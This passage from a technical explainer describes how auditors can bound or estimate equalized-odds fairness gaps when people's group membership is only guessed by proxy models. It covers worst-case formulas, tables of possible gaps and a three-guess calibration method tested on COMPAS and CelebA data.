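The ranges of Kallus and colleagues require group probabilities for every combination of features, which is impractical when the features are, say, the pixels of an X-ray. The worst-case method of Bharti and colleagues needs only the guesses, labels and decisions, plus two error totals from whoever built the guessing model. Let U₀ be the share of all people who belong to group 1 but have the guess 0, and U₁ the share who belong to group 0 but have the guess 1. For a label y, write Q(z) for Pr(Z = z, Y = y), m(z) for the measured rates, and Δ for U₀ − U₁. The true gap then lies between B − C₁ and B + C₀, where

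B = Q(1) × m(1) / (Q(1) + Δ) − Q(0) × m(0) / (Q(0) − Δ)

C₀ = U₀ × ( 1 / (Q(1) + Δ) + 1 / (Q(0) − Δ) )

C₁ = U₁ × ( 1 / (Q(1) + Δ) + 1 / (Q(0) − Δ) ).

The size of the gap is at most the larger of |B + C₀| and |B − C₁|.

The formula comes from counting people. The developer doesn't know how the errors divide between the labels, so the worst case is that they all fall in label y. True group 1 then makes up Q(1) − U₁ + U₀ = Q(1) + Δ of the population with that label, and true group 0 makes up Q(0) − Δ. Suppose the classifier approves everyone in true group 1 whose group was guessed wrong, and rejects everyone in true group 0 whose group was guessed wrong. Approvals are then Q(1) × m(1) + U₀ in true group 1 and Q(0) × m(0) − U₀ in true group 0. Dividing each by the size of its group and subtracting group 0's rate from group 1's gives B + C₀. If the classifier does the opposite, the difference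 is B − C₁.

Both patterns need enough approvals and rejections in each guessed group, so the theorem assumes

U₀ / Q(0) ≤ m(0) ≤ 1 − U₀ / Q(0), and likewise for guessed group 1 with U₁ and Q(1).

A developer can check this from the available data, unlike the independence condition.

In the two neighbourhoods in the north and south, both measured rates are 0.5 and 20% of guesses are wrong. If everyone would repay, Q(0) and Q(1) are 0.5, U₀ and U₁ are 0.1, and the formula gives a bound of 0.4, as in the linear program. If only half the applicants would repay, Q(0) and Q(1) are 0.25 and the bound rises to 0.8, because all the wrong guesses might be about people who would repay. Knowing the error rate within each label brings the bound back to 0.4.

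The width of the range is C₀ + C₁, which depends on the guesses and not on the classifier's decisions. Post-processing can at best centre the range on zero, so the largest possible violation is still half the width. In a simulation by Bharti and colleagues with 4% of guesses wrong, divided equally between the groups, post-processing could only guarantee a violation of at most about 0.15.

In Bharti and colleagues' experiments, the assumption held for chest X-rays and for data on footballers, where a model guessed nationality from names. It failed for false positive rates in California census data, where the task was to predict whether people had public health insurance. The classifier's false positive rates were so low that the formula gave no guarantee, even though the guesses of people's sex were very accurate. This is a limitation of the formula more than of the data, because low rates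 limit how large a hidden gap can be. The researchers expect that the assumption can be dropped, but that the bound would then be more complicated.

### When the ranges are too wide to decide

An auditor can certify that a classifier meets a tolerance only if every possible true gap lies within it. The next table gives the largest possible true gap when both measured rates are 0.5, assuming the groups are the same size, the labels are equally common, and there are as many errors in one direction as in the other.

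| Guesses wrong | Error rate known for the label | Only error totals known |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

To certify a gap below 0.05, no more than 2.5% of guesses can be wrong, or 1.25% if only the totals are known. Guesses of race from names and addresses are far less accurate than this.

The true gap is even harder to bound when one group is small. If group 1 makes up 10% of the people with a given label and the guesses are wrong for 20% of each group, both measured approval rates could be 0.5 whether the lender approves all of group 1 or none of it. If the guesses are wrong for only 2% of each group, the true gap could still be as large as 0.11 in either direction.

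Showing that a gap exists is sometimes easier, because the auditor needs only a range for the true gap that excludes zero. With groups of equal size and 20% of guesses wrong within the label, a measured gap above 0.4 is enough. Few audits will find a gap that large, so with guesses of ordinary quality, the data usually cannot establish whether a gap exists.

Elzayn and colleagues compute two estimates of the gap from group probabilities. One is the weighted estimate, which errs when members of the two groups with the same probability get different decisions. The other is the slope from a regression of decisions on the probability of belonging to group 1, which amounts to inverting the noise when the guess is two-valued. This estimate errs when, within a true group, people with a higher probability get different decisions from the rest. If both differences favour group 1, or both disfavour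 it, the true gap lies between the two estimates. A small sample with known groups can help check whether this condition holds.

The sample with known groups is needed only to check that the two differences have the same sign. They have opposite signs in the example with the north and the south, where group 1 does better within each neighbourhood but southerners do worse within each group. Both estimates are zero although the true gap is 0.32, so an auditor who skipped the check would miss it. On voter registration and COMPAS data, Elzayn and colleagues obtained bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than those from previous methods.

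Three works from 2025 and 2026 continue this line of research, but none narrows the ranges for equalized odds. Xin and colleagues explain biases without proposing new bounds. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) also combines a company's data with public data, and lists the joint distributions that fit both. In 25,000 simulated audits with three yes-or-no variables, the ranges always contained the true value. For the difference in approval rates, the midpoint of the range had a mean error of −0.002, but the standard deviation was 0.15, so the midpoint is a poor estimate for any single audit. The paper studies measures that compare approval rates and ignore the true label.

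*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) bounds two other criteria. Multiaccuracy requires a model's predicted probabilities to be right on average in every group, and multicalibration also requires this at each level of the prediction. For both, the violation for a true group exceeds the violation for the guessed group by at most the share of people with the wrong guess. This bound looks much tighter than those for equalized odds partly because both criteria measure a group's error as a share of the whole population, so a group that makes up 2% of people can never have a violation above 0.02. Equalized odds divides by the size of the group, which magnifies the same uncertainty.

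### Calibration with three guesses

Zhu and colleagues aim for an exact answer instead of a range. They replace the assumption that errors are unrelated to the prediction with an assumption about several guesses of a person's group. Their method uses three models that each guess the group, perhaps poorly. Among people who received the same prediction, it estimates how often members of each true group get each guess. It then uses these error rates to recover the true rates. For equalized odds, the calculation must also condition on the label.

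The error rates can be estimated from how often the three models' guesses agree. If the models have the same error rates and make their errors independently, there are three unknowns among approved applicants who would repay: the share who belong to group 1, and the chance of a wrong guess in each group. Each applicant gets zero, one, two or three guesses of "group 1". The four shares of applicants, one for each count, sum to one, so they give three equations for the three unknowns, while two models would give only two equations.

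In the example with the north and the south, the single guess divides the 250 approved applicants equally between the groups, as it would for a fair classifier that approved a random half of each group. Two more guesses with the same error rates and independent errors would distinguish the two classifiers. The unfair classifier's approvals include 165 members of group 1, of whom 27% have the wrong guess, and 85 members of group 0, of whom 6% do. All three guesses would be "group 0" for about 74 of the approved applicants, compared with 65 under the fair classifier.

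The method requires each model to be informative among people with the same prediction, which for two groups means better than chance. The guesses must also be independent of each other, with the same error rates, among people who share a true group and a prediction.

Shared features can violate this second requirement as well as the independence condition. If all three models guessed from the neighbourhood, their guesses would always agree. The method would then estimate their error rates as zero and the gap as zero, when the true gap is 0.32. Zhu and colleagues recommend using models trained on different data sources, and suggest checking independence with a standard statistical test on the guesses. But without the true groups, such a test can't separate shared errors from correct guesses, since any two informative guesses agree more often than they would by chance.

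They tested the method on COMPAS, with race as the attribute, and on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where the classifier detects smiles and the attribute is gender. The table gives the error in the estimated equalized odds disparity as a percentage of the true disparity. One version of the method estimates separate error rates for each prediction, as the theory requires, and the other uses a single set for everyone.

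| Data | Accuracy of guesses | Uncorrected | Separate error rates | Single set of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, seven classifiers | 69% | 42–54% | 19–49% | 12–32% |
| CelebA | 82% | 25% | 0.1% | 6% |
| CelebA | 76% | 45% | 9% | 11% |
| CelebA | 65% | 63% | 19% | 11% |
| CelebA | 58% | 79% | 8% | 24% |

On COMPAS, weighting people by group probabilities did worse than no correction, with errors of 60% to 70%. The version with separate error rates helped only a little for most classifiers, and for one it increased the error from 46% to 49%. Using a single set of error rates worked better for all seven classifiers, but it assumes that the error rates don't depend on the prediction, which is the assumption the method was meant to drop. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to violations of their requirements, which is plausible because all three models predicted race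 from names.

On CelebA, the researchers added random noise to one accurate model's guesses, then simulated the other two sets from the result. The errors are close to independent by design, so the good results confirm the mathematics but do not show that a company could find three suitable models.
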